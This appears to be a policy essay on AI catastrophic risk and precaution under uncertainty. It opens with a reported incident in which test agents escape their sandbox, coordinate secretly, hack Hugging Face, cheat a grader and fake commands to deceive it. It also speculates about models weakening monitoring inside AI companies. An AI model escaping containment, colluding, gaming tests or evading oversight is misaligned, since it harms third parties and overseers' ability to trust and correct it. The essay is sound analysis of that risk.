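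| 26 May | An agent gets onto the internet without permission |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet |
| 5 July | Security staff respond to an outage that the agents have caused, then rebuild the system |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
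| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its models were responsible |

OpenAI's staff therefore saw a sign about six weeks before the break-in. But the people who dealt with the outage in July didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, so they accidentally cleared it and let the tests resume. In its first statement, OpenAI said its own security team had discovered the activity. According to the later chronology, the team's alert came three days after Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly.

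The agents were trying to pass a test in which each had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed on the message board came from those 198. Most of them had already found the right answer by cheating, but they believed that the automatic grader would also check their method, so they kept looking for ways to satisfy it. The grader did not check their method, and the attack did not improve their scores. A few agents read the board and refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

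OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", but it was much less serious than the disaster or near-disaster Alexander means by the term. Hugging Face recovered, nobody was hurt, and most people outside the industry could ignore it.

### Bad engineering or a loss of control

Newport regards the attack as negligence and the harm as "entirely avoidable". He thinks the trouble should end if companies follow ordinary research safety rules and concentrate on useful products. If they carry on as they are, he expects more hacking, but not extinction.

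Some of OpenAI's findings support him. When the company repeated the test with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. OpenAI also has a program that monitors models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company calculates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This second result is weaker evidence, because OpenAI had used its investigation to make the monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

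Ajeya Cotra took part in an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, and drew a much darker conclusion. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that she had expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately. Instead, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had found a way to communicate, and 700 of them worked together on the attack. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. In about 7 per cent of the records the investigators examined, an agent had pretended to run one command while running another. This was meant to fool the automatic grader, but human investigators would have relied on the same records.

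Cotra wrote that the attack seemed over 50 per cent of the way from the cheating known six months earlier to a complete takeover by AI. No scale exists for measuring that distance, so the figure is little more than an expression of alarm. Cotra's prediction is more useful. Cotra thinks that by about the end of February 2027, models will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models, weaken the monitoring and gain control as the company handed over more of its work. Cotra isn't sure that another clear warning will come before it is too late.

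OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so they saw only part of what happened. In the following six days, the agents resumed attacking OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. Cotra says that the investigators can't rule out successful tampering with records after 13 July.

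Newport's reading implies that such incidents will come mainly from badly supervised experiments and become rarer as supervision improves. Cotra's implies that some agents will deceive people even under supervision. These predictions are hard to check against events because a successful deception looks like good behaviour. Suppose that nobody has found a hidden operation by March 2027. That would cut the odds that one exists to a tenth of what they were if the companies' searches had a 90% chance of catching it, but would hardly change the odds if that chance were 10%. So the companies need to know how good their searches are, which they could measure by planting misbehaviour and seeing how often the monitors find it.

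There have been many smaller failures. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. In security tests during the summer, models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords.

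The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, reported in August that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. It stopped its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By 1 October it could resume most of the tests it had stopped, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI isn't trying to build a superintelligence, so Newport's theory that belief in superintelligence causes these accidents is too narrow. His view that ordinary precautions can fix the problem holds up better, because AISI had a visible failure, learned from it and continued testing.

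### How quickly an ability can appear

AISI has also measured how fast models are improving at hacking by having them try to break into a simulated computer network, called a cyber range. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

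AISI then spent five months on a much harder range called Zero Energy, which had stronger defences and no way in left on purpose. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that two OpenAI models had broken in without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote in a post, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

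Twelve successes in a row are unlikely to be luck, since even a model that succeeded 78 per cent of the time would manage that only one time in 20. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168, compared with 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The conditions favoured the attackers, as Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's standard Windows protections. Individual machines had automatic protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders. The network was small, had no real users and, unlike most companies' networks, didn't rely on cloud services. A configuration error also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. We therefore can't infer from the result how often these models would succeed against a well-defended bank. It does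 show a large change since April, because GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantages and made no progress.

A steady improvement can produce this kind of jump. If an attack has 32 steps, and a model completes each with probability s, it completes the whole attack with probability

P = s³²

When s rises from 0.9 to 0.99, P rises from about 3 per cent to about 72 per cent. Someone who counted only completed attacks would see almost nothing and then a sudden leap, even if measurements of the separate steps had shown the model getting better. Whether a danger is visible in advance can therefore depend on what people measure.

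A model that fails the hardest test can still do harm. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but agents running on it took private data during the attack on Hugging Face.

Outside the laboratory, the warnings came before the harm. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform cyberattacks and defences within months. By late September software companies were repairing flaws at a record rate, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). On 3 November experts still had not seen one, though Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was now predicting it (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September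 and said the attackers had used no new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

These reports may not all count the same thing, since AI-assisted attacks could rise while the total stayed flat. But if the agency is right about September, the rise began weeks before anyone announced it. A company that waited for the attack figures would have lost five months it could have used to repair its systems, though most companies could recover from that mistake.

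### What people knew in early 2020

The start of the Covid-19 pandemic shows how harmful such a delay can be. On 31 December 2019 health officials in Wuhan, China, announced a cluster of pneumonia cases of unknown cause. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January, and two days later Thailand confirmed a case in a traveller from Wuhan. On 20 January Zhong Nanshan, a prominent Chinese doctor, confirmed on television that the virus was spreading between people, and on 23 January the authorities sealed off Wuhan. The next day *The Lancet* published a description of 41 early hospital patients, six of whom had died. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 30 January, when it knew of 98 cases and no deaths outside China.

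On 14 January the WHO had posted that preliminary Chinese investigations had found "no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission". Two weeks into an outbreak, we would expect little clear evidence even if the virus could spread between people, so the lack of evidence was hardly reassuring. On the same day Maria Van Kerkhove, a WHO expert, told reporters that some spread between people was certainly possible, given what was known about similar viruses.

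The phrase had hidden a probable danger in January, but it could also hide probable good news. In April 2020 the WHO warned that there was no evidence that people who had recovered from Covid-19 were protected against catching it again. A day later it explained that it expected most of them to have some protection.

Waiting for deaths is especially costly when a disease is growing exponentially. In a simplified epidemic, infections double every three days, and one infected person in 100 dies, three weeks after catching the virus. The first death means that roughly 100 people had caught it three weeks earlier. Infections have since doubled seven times, so the number is now about

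100 × 2⁷ = 12,800

By the time a government reacts to the first death, there are already thousands of cases, and each further week of delay multiplies that number by about five.

The British government ordered people to stay at home on 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's November 2025 report on political decisions cited modelling which estimated that giving the order a week earlier would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July, a reduction of 48 per cent. The exact number is open to argument, because nobody can observe what would have happened and people had begun to stay at home before the order. The inquiry also thought that earlier and milder measures might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. If so, acting on the indirect evidence available in January and February could have meant less restriction of people's freedom as well as fewer deaths.

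### The pandemic that never came

In February 1976 a young soldier died of a new swine flu at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Tests suggested that more than 200 others had caught it, and scientists feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American.

More than 40 million people received the vaccine that autumn, but the outbreak never spread beyond the base. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse and sometimes kill, for every 100,000 people vaccinated, making about 400 people seriously ill. Officials stopped the programme in December. It is hard to tell how much harm the Y2K repairs prevented, but the vaccinations prevented none, because the virus had vanished before they began.

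Taking the threat seriously was reasonable in February. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a review for the US government, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised officials for combining the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to use it. The government could have made the vaccine, stored it and waited to see whether anybody outside Fort Dix fell ill. Neustadt and Fineberg also found that officials hadn't prepared to reconsider the plan if the evidence changed.

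Storing a vaccine is a good compromise if doctors would notice a new outbreak and could distribute the doses quickly enough. An equivalent for AI might be to develop and test ways to shut down rogue agents in advance. That would cost far less than a ban, and nobody would be harmed if the agents never appeared. But people would still have to notice the agents in time to shut them down.

### The evidence dilemma

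The *International AI Safety Report* calls this difficulty the "evidence dilemma". More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, worked on its second edition, which came out in February 2026 with the backing of over 30 countries. It describes AI as improving quickly while evidence about the risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

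The 2026 edition adds that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Doctors don't face this problem with a virus, because it doesn't change its behavior when it is being examined.

The observable-threat rule escapes the dilemma by always waiting. Vaccinating everybody at the first sign of a new flu is the opposite choice, and the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign shows how that can go wrong. But the dilemma is less severe if governments can get the evidence sooner, which is what the main policy proposals try to achieve.

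### California's answer

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to guard against catastrophic harm. He wanted rules based on firmer evidence and asked a group of experts for advice. The group, led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

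The California report would have governments treat predictions based on technical methods and historical experience as evidence, along with observed harm. Its example is that we needn't watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage. This is sound. The physicists who built the first one expected a huge explosion before they tested it, because they had measured how plutonium nuclei split and could calculate what would follow. Nobody has a comparable theory of when people would lose control of an AI, so the example supports prediction in general better than it supports any particular prediction about superintelligence. The California experts say that they are uncertain whether the most extreme warnings are right, but that doing nothing would have extremely serious consequences if they are.

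The experts also cite tobacco companies, which knew about the harm from smoking long before the public did and worked to obscure it. In such cases the evidence exists but is hard to get. They therefore recommend that developers disclose more about their safety practices, let outsiders test their models, and report things that go wrong. They also recommend that the law protect employees who speak up.

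Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incidents covered include a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The law applies whether or not such a disaster has ever happened. Developers with yearly revenues above $500 million must publish how they assess and reduce these risks. They must also send summaries to the state of their assessments of models they use only internally, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

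SB 53 defines an incident more narrowly. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also qualify, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows that the catastrophic risk has materially increased. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so lawyers could argue about whether a similar attack would have to be reported. If smaller failures are supposed to warn us of larger ones, a reporting law should also cover failures that injure nobody.

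### How much proof a rule needs

Researchers disagree about how much evidence governments should require before they regulate AI. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued that a high standard of proof leads to the systematic neglect of harms that are diffuse, new or inside a company, because the harms that get studied are the ones that are easy to measure. They showed that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil-fuel industry in the 1980s used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. They argued that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce more evidence, and proposed 15 goals for regulators that would do this.

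Rishi Bommasani and colleagues defended evidence-based policy in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in July 2025. The group included Narayanan and all three leaders of the California report. They wanted policy to follow scientific understanding but also wanted governments to speed up that understanding. They recommended encouraging companies to test models before release, protecting outside researchers from legal threats, and monitoring for harm once models are in use.

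The two groups would therefore support many of the same laws and differ mainly in emphasis. Bommasani and colleagues worry more about rules based on weak science, while Casper and colleagues worry more about companies that profit while everyone waits for stronger science. The history of tobacco supports the second worry, though a company that asks for evidence in order to delay rules may still be right that the evidence is weak.

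Much of the disagreement disappears if more burdensome rules require stronger evidence. Requiring a company to record its agents' escapes imposes little burden and is easy to reverse, so a plausible concern is enough to justify it. Forbidding the company to train a larger model imposes a much greater burden and needs a much stronger case, which the records might eventually supply or undermine. Newport's demand that Congress question OpenAI about its experiments would impose little burden, and someone who shared Cotra's fears could support it too.

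Such rules still depend on what companies know about their own AI systems. In late May 2026 the relevant facts were available inside OpenAI, and a good reporting system could have passed them on to people who would have stopped the tests. If agents learn to hide their actions from the company too, it will unknowingly file inaccurate reports.

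## What a small or unknown probability should do to a decision

Even a government that received honest reports from every AI company would probably never learn the true chance of extinction, but it could make some decisions without knowing it. If a measure is worth taking at any probability above 0.1 per cent, people who put the risk at 1 per cent and people who put it at 20 per cent can both support it. We can therefore start by asking how high the probability has to be before the decision changes.

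### What a six-month delay would have to achieve

Suppose that governments could delay the most powerful AI by six months. Every input in this example is invented except the world's population, which is about 8.2 billion. The extra time lets researchers remove a tenth of the risk of extinction, p. It also postpones medical advances that AI would have brought, so 500,000 people die who would otherwise have lived. The expected number of lives saved is

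0.1 × p × 8,200,000,000 = 820,000,000p

If p is 0.1 per cent, the delay saves 820,000 expected lives, which is more than the 500,000 it costs. If p is 0.05 per cent, it saves only 410,000. The two sides balance at

p = 500,000 / 820,000,000 ≈ 0.0006

or about 0.06 per cent.

Some arguments for reducing existential risk count the trillions of people who might live in the future, and a sceptic may refuse to count people who don't exist. This example counts only people who are alive now. It also counts every death equally. The average person would lose perhaps 40 years of life in an extinction, while many of the patients would be old, so counting years of life instead of deaths would probably lower the break-even figure.

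A threshold of 0.06 per cent is below most published estimates. Even the sceptical group in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.12 per cent. If we treat all of that as extinction risk, the delay would save 984,000 expected lives.

But the other inputs matter as much as p. If C is the number of lives the delay costs, r is the share of the risk it removes and N is the population, the break-even probability is

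p* = C / (rN)

If the delay removed only a hundredth of the risk, the threshold would rise to about 0.6 per cent. The tournament's median superforecaster, whose estimate was 0.38 per cent, would then oppose the delay, and the median AI expert, whose estimate was 3 per cent, would still support it. If the delay also led to five million deaths, the threshold would be about 6 per cent and both would oppose it. The value of r could even be negative if a less careful company or country used the time to get ahead.

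Both sides have reasons to dispute r. Pinker expects ordinary testing to make AI safe, so he might think six more months would add little. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. On that view, the danger is great, but six months might not remove a tenth of the risk.

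The legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends this kind of break-even calculation to officials who know the range of a benefit but not the probabilities within it. In an example from Sunstein (2024), *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and will bring between $150 million and $5 billion in benefits, so it is worthwhile wherever in that range the benefit falls. The method fails when the range includes the break-even point, as it does for anyone who thinks the risk from AI might be as low as one in a million or as high as one in ten.

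### Better safe than sorry

People who distrust such calculations often turn to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require action against a serious threat before anyone has proved the threat is real. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the idea owes much to cases such as asbestos, where it was often too late to prevent severe harm by the time scientists had established the link with lung disease.

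The weak form of the precautionary principle appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) calls the weak versions a truism, since people buy smoke alarms without being certain of a fire. But Sunstein thinks the truism is needed. In one survey, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until we are sure it is a problem. The observable-threat rule sets a similar requirement for people who worry about AI, and the weak principle is enough to reject it. However, the weak principle doesn't determine which measures are cost-effective.

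The strong form goes much further. In 1998, a group of scientists, officials and activists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin declared that anyone proposing a potentially harmful activity should bear the burden of proof. As Sunstein defines it, the strong principle requires governments to regulate anything that has a minimally plausible scientific chance of making people ill, injuring them or damaging the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost.

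Sunstein objects that the strong principle leads "in no direction at all", because every choice carries some risk. It forbids training a more powerful model, which might contribute to extinction, but it also forbids refusing to train one, which might leave people to die of diseases the model would have helped to cure. Amodei describes the same conflict in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, and that building it too fast is reckless.

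Sunstein thinks the strong principle seems useful only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing a gain, and they notice dangers that are easy to picture. Pinker blames the second habit for high estimates of AI risk. Both habits could mislead either side, since someone who has just read "AI 2027" may forget the patients, while someone whose father is dying may think only of them.

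Sachs (2011) defends the strong form and argues that it would give practical guidance for strengthening the weak American law on toxic chemicals. This partly answers Sunstein's objection, because a burden of proof need not paralyse anyone who can meet it. Drug companies meet one when they test a new medicine before selling it, and doctors know how to run those trials. But nobody knows what evidence would show that a superintelligence was safe, so the same burden might amount to a ban on superintelligence.

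### Choosing by the worst outcome

Sunstein later proposed two narrower principles in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006). When a harm would be irreversible and officials don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later, as a buyer might pay a deposit to hold a house until the surveyor reports. When a harm would be catastrophic, they should take special precautions against the worst case. One reason, he argues in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006), is that politicians may delay without justification when the costs are immediate and the benefits are in the distant future.

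The principle for catastrophic harm draws on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in which you must choose between two options without knowing any of the probabilities. With A, you will either receive $100 or be shot, and with B, you will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Under maximin you would choose B, as most of us would.

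Maximin can also lead to bad choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that yields 7 or 6 with one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin favors the first, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions, three of which he took from the philosopher John Rawls. The conditions are that we have no reliable probabilities, we care little about what we could gain above the guaranteed minimum, the rejected options could end in something unacceptable, and the threat is realistic.

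Extinction is an unacceptable outcome, and Sunstein thinks the probabilities are unknown too. He asks whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent, and doubts that anyone has a basis for answering. But he says that eliminating the worst cases would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, so AI doesn't meet the condition that we care little about gains. In *Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020), he calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general. He adds that new technologies sometimes offer "miracles", unlikely or uncertain outcomes with enormous benefits, which may be the mirror image of the worst case.

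Money is also limited. Sunstein imagines a society that faces up to a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with as many lesser dangers whose odds it knows. If it spends its money eliminating the catastrophes, it may have nothing left for a very bad danger with a 90 per cent chance of happening.

A related rule, minimax regret, takes account of lost benefits. An option's regret is how much worse off it leaves us than the best choice would have, had we known the truth. We compare the options' greatest possible regrets and pick the option with the smallest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping a technology is worth 0 whatever happens, while continuing is worth −100 if the technology is dangerous and +40 if it is safe. The greatest regret is 40 for stopping and 100 for continuing, so minimax regret favors stopping. If a safe technology were worth +150, the greatest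 regret for stopping would rise to 150, and the rule would favor continuing. Maximin favors stopping in both cases.

Sunstein recommends that officials use judgement, asking how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes and how much they would lose by eliminating the worst case. He concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable, including for AI, when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He accepts that we may end up taking too many such measures.

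Sunstein agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that we may have no usable probability, but he still thinks we may act. He accepts much of the evidence claim and rejects the decision claim. However, "strong protective measures" could mean anything from regular audits to a ban, and his willingness to accept too many precautions is hard to reconcile with his own warning about lost miracles.

### Risks that end the game

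Nassim Taleb, who writes about extreme events, and four colleagues think some risks should not enter a cost-benefit calculation. Their paper, *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014), distinguishes harm from ruin. A gambler who loses half his money can win it back, but one who loses everything cannot keep playing.

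If each exposure to a danger brings ruin with probability q, the chance of ruin after n independent exposures is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each exposure carries a one in ten thousand chance of ruin, the total chance of ruin is about 10 per cent after 1,000 exposures, 63 per cent after 10,000 and 99 per cent after 50,000. Someone who judges each exposure separately can find every one reasonable and still face almost certain ruin. Taleb and colleagues conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

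They add that because extinction lasts forever, its harm is infinite. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinite harm is infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. They also reject the demand for visible evidence, because in a case of ruin the evidence arrives "by definition" too late. They would use the principle only against dangers that could spread through a whole system and destroy it. They don't apply it to nuclear energy in the same way, because they consider its harm comparatively limited.

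The argument from repetition is sound if q stays the same. But if the risk starts at one in ten thousand and halves each time, the total over an endless series is about one in five thousand. AI developers expose us to a new risk with each more powerful generation of models, and nobody knows whether that risk is rising or falling. Better alignment research would reduce it, while greater capability might increase it. The argument is therefore a reason to consider the total risk across all generations, which a company deciding on its next model may not do.

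If extinction is treated as infinitely bad, we can't say that one policy is safer than another as long as each leaves some chance of extinction. A one in a billion chance is then exactly as bad in expectation as a one in ten chance, since both come to infinity. Taleb and colleagues avoid this problem by treating some risks as practically zero, on the grounds that the Earth has survived billions of years of natural variation. But someone then has to decide which risks are practically zero, and Pinker would put AI among them.

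Taleb and colleagues' application of the principle also gives reason for caution. They wanted severe limits on genetically modified crops, and ten years later Sunstein wrote that genetically modified crops and nuclear power looked "badly out of date" as examples for such arguments. Taleb and colleagues would point out that ten years without a disaster is weak evidence about the risk of a rare one. But the limits would have had a downside, because, as Sunstein notes, such crops might provide cheap food to people in extreme poverty.

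### Losses with no upper limit

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman published a result about climate change that people often call the dismal theorem. It concerns fat-tailed distributions, in which the probability of an extreme loss falls slowly as the loss gets larger. Weitzman argued that limited data leave us with a fat tail even if the true distribution of climate outcomes doesn't have one, because we aren't sure how widely those outcomes can vary.

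The theorem combines this with the idea that money matters more to the poor. Suppose an extra pound becomes 100 times as valuable each time income falls to a tenth of its previous level, and each further fall is a tenth as likely as the one before.

| Share of today's income left | Probability | Value of an extra pound | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
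| 1/1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |

The numbers in the last column keep growing, so their sum has no limit. An extra pound that was sure to reach the future would then be infinitely valuable, and people today should give up almost anything to provide it. If the probability fell a thousandfold at each step instead, the last column would read 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and the sum would be finite. Whether the sum is finite therefore depends on the probabilities of the least likely outcomes, which we know least about.

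William Nordhaus, another economist who studied climate change, replied that the infinity comes from an assumption about values. In Weitzman's model, people would pay without limit to avoid the slightest chance of losing everything. Nordhaus pointed out that by this reasoning we should spend any sum to remove a tiny risk from an asteroid, and nobody behaves that way. If extinction is extremely bad but not infinitely bad, the amount worth spending has a limit. Weitzman accepted that there had to be a limit but thought the answer would depend heavily on where an economist set it.

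Nordhaus's criticism defeats the claim that we should pay any price, but a smaller lesson still applies to AI. An unlikely extreme can contribute most of the expected loss. The most probable outcome may be that AI companies keep control of their systems, but someone who plans only for that outcome could overlook most of the expected loss.

### Pascal's mugging

Sceptics may suspect that all these arguments are a way of frightening people with large numbers. The best-known illustration of this worry comes from Yudkowsky, who devised it in 2007 as a puzzle about expected value. An unarmed stranger asks you for £5 and threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people if you refuse. You think the chance that he is telling the truth is one in 10²⁰. If he says he will kill 10³⁰ people, refusing him means 10¹⁰ expected deaths, more than the population of the Earth. He can always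 name a larger number. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven is a good reason to believe in God.

We might reply that the stranger becomes less believable as his number grows. This reply works only if our confidence in him falls at least as fast as the number rises, and it isn't obvious why it must.

Another answer is to ignore sufficiently small probabilities. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested treating any probability below 1 in 10,000 as zero, because that was roughly a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, and men that age don't usually worry about dying that day. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended a similar policy in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). His own threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion (2 × 10¹⁵), and he thinks other people may reasonably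 choose different ones.

Petra Kosonen, another philosopher, has worked out how such a rule might be stated. The obvious version ignores every outcome below the threshold, but its results depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. A 1 per cent chance of extinction could be divided into 100,000 detailed stories, each with a one in ten million chance, and the rule would then ignore all of them. Kosonen also examines a version that arranges all outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends, where the combined probability is below the threshold, so that the 100,000 stories count together. But Kosonen has also argued that people who ignore small probabilities can be caught in a "money pump", a series of trades that each seem acceptable but together leave them worse off.

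Ignoring risks below a threshold also causes trouble when many people do it. If 10,000 companies each take a risk of nine in ten million, and each ignores risks below one in a million, the total risk is nearly 1 per cent, although no company has done anything it considers dangerous.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that the difficulty goes deeper in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers a ticket for ten years that works with a probability of 99.9 per cent. This seems a good trade, and so does the next one, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 such trades the person has a ticket for an unimaginably long life, but the chance that it works is

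0.999⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻²²

and the person almost certainly dies that night.

Someone who maximises expected years of life accepts every trade, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. Someone with a threshold eventually refuses a life ten times as long because the chance of getting it is 0.1 per cent lower, and would still refuse if the devil offered a life a trillion times as long. They call this timid. The only alternative is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Every theory has at least one of these three unattractive features, so the paradox doesn't show that thresholds are wrong. But a theory that escapes the mugger by avoiding recklessness must accept one of the other two.

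### Where the AI estimates lie

Most published estimates are high enough that we needn't settle any of this. The sceptical forecasters' 0.12 per cent is 12 times Buffon's threshold and more than two trillion times Monton's. The lowest figure in this debate is a median of about 1 in 15 million, from people who answered in the form "1 in X". Buffon would ignore a probability that small, but Monton wouldn't. Anyone who wants to dismiss extinction by AI as a case of Pascal's mugging must first show that all these figures are much too high.

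A person might also apply the threshold to the difference an action makes, which can be much smaller than the risk itself. If extinction has a 1 per cent chance and one researcher's career removes a millionth of that risk, the career changes the probability by one in 100 million. Buffon would ignore this change too. But if 100,000 researchers reasoned the same way, they would leave a tenth of the risk in place. The same problem arises with voting and vaccination. One vote rarely decides an election, so a person who ignores tiny chances would have little reason to vote. A government that can act on behalf of everyone should assess the whole programme of research.

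### What precaution costs

Once the probability is large enough to count, the downsides of precaution matter more, and sceptics are right to stress them. Lost benefits are the easiest to include in the calculation. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die worldwide each year. If AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a six-month delay would lead to three million more deaths, and the break-even probability in the earlier example would rise from 0.06 to nearly 0.4 per cent. But the delay would lead to fewer deaths at first if hospitals adopt new treatments as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

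Money and attention may also go to the wrong danger. In May 2023 many leading AI researchers and executives signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied that people misusing AI would cause serious harm long before a machine did so on its own. They thought most of the signatories expected runaway AI to require a major scientific advance that nobody could predict. If so, harms that we can already reduce deserve priority. This argument depends on how far away the advance is, and METR's findings at Anthropic have made it harder than it was in 2023 to assume that it is a way off. Although Lazar and colleagues objected to ranking extinction so high, they endorsed the precautionary principle and wanted concrete steps against dangers that had not yet appeared.

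They also worried that the executives who signed were in the best position to gain wealth and influence from AI, and that the rules those executives proposed would strengthen that position. Karpf (2026) makes a similar criticism of Amodei in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noting that he is very concerned about AI but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Karpf also says that outside monitors won't have the effect of bank regulators unless a government can impose serious penalties.

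Concentrated power differs from the other downsides because it could itself become an existential catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a licensing scheme lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points but raises the chance of a permanent tyranny by 0.2 points. Whether the scheme is worthwhile depends on how bad we think such a tyranny would be, and a calculation that counts only deaths would leave that harm out. The risk of tyranny is a stronger objection to strict controls run by a few companies or governments than to research or to the independent testing that Karpf wants to give some force.

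Pinker's worry about fatalism belongs in the calculation too, because people who have given up won't use the extra time well. The evidence that warnings cause fatalism is thin, but the way people present a probability could make fatalism more likely. A bare "20 per cent" makes the outcome sound like a matter of chance. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects that picture and says that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. An estimate of the risk with and without a particular precaution would be less discouraging, and more useful to anyone deciding whether to take that precaution.

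### Anthropic's six weeks

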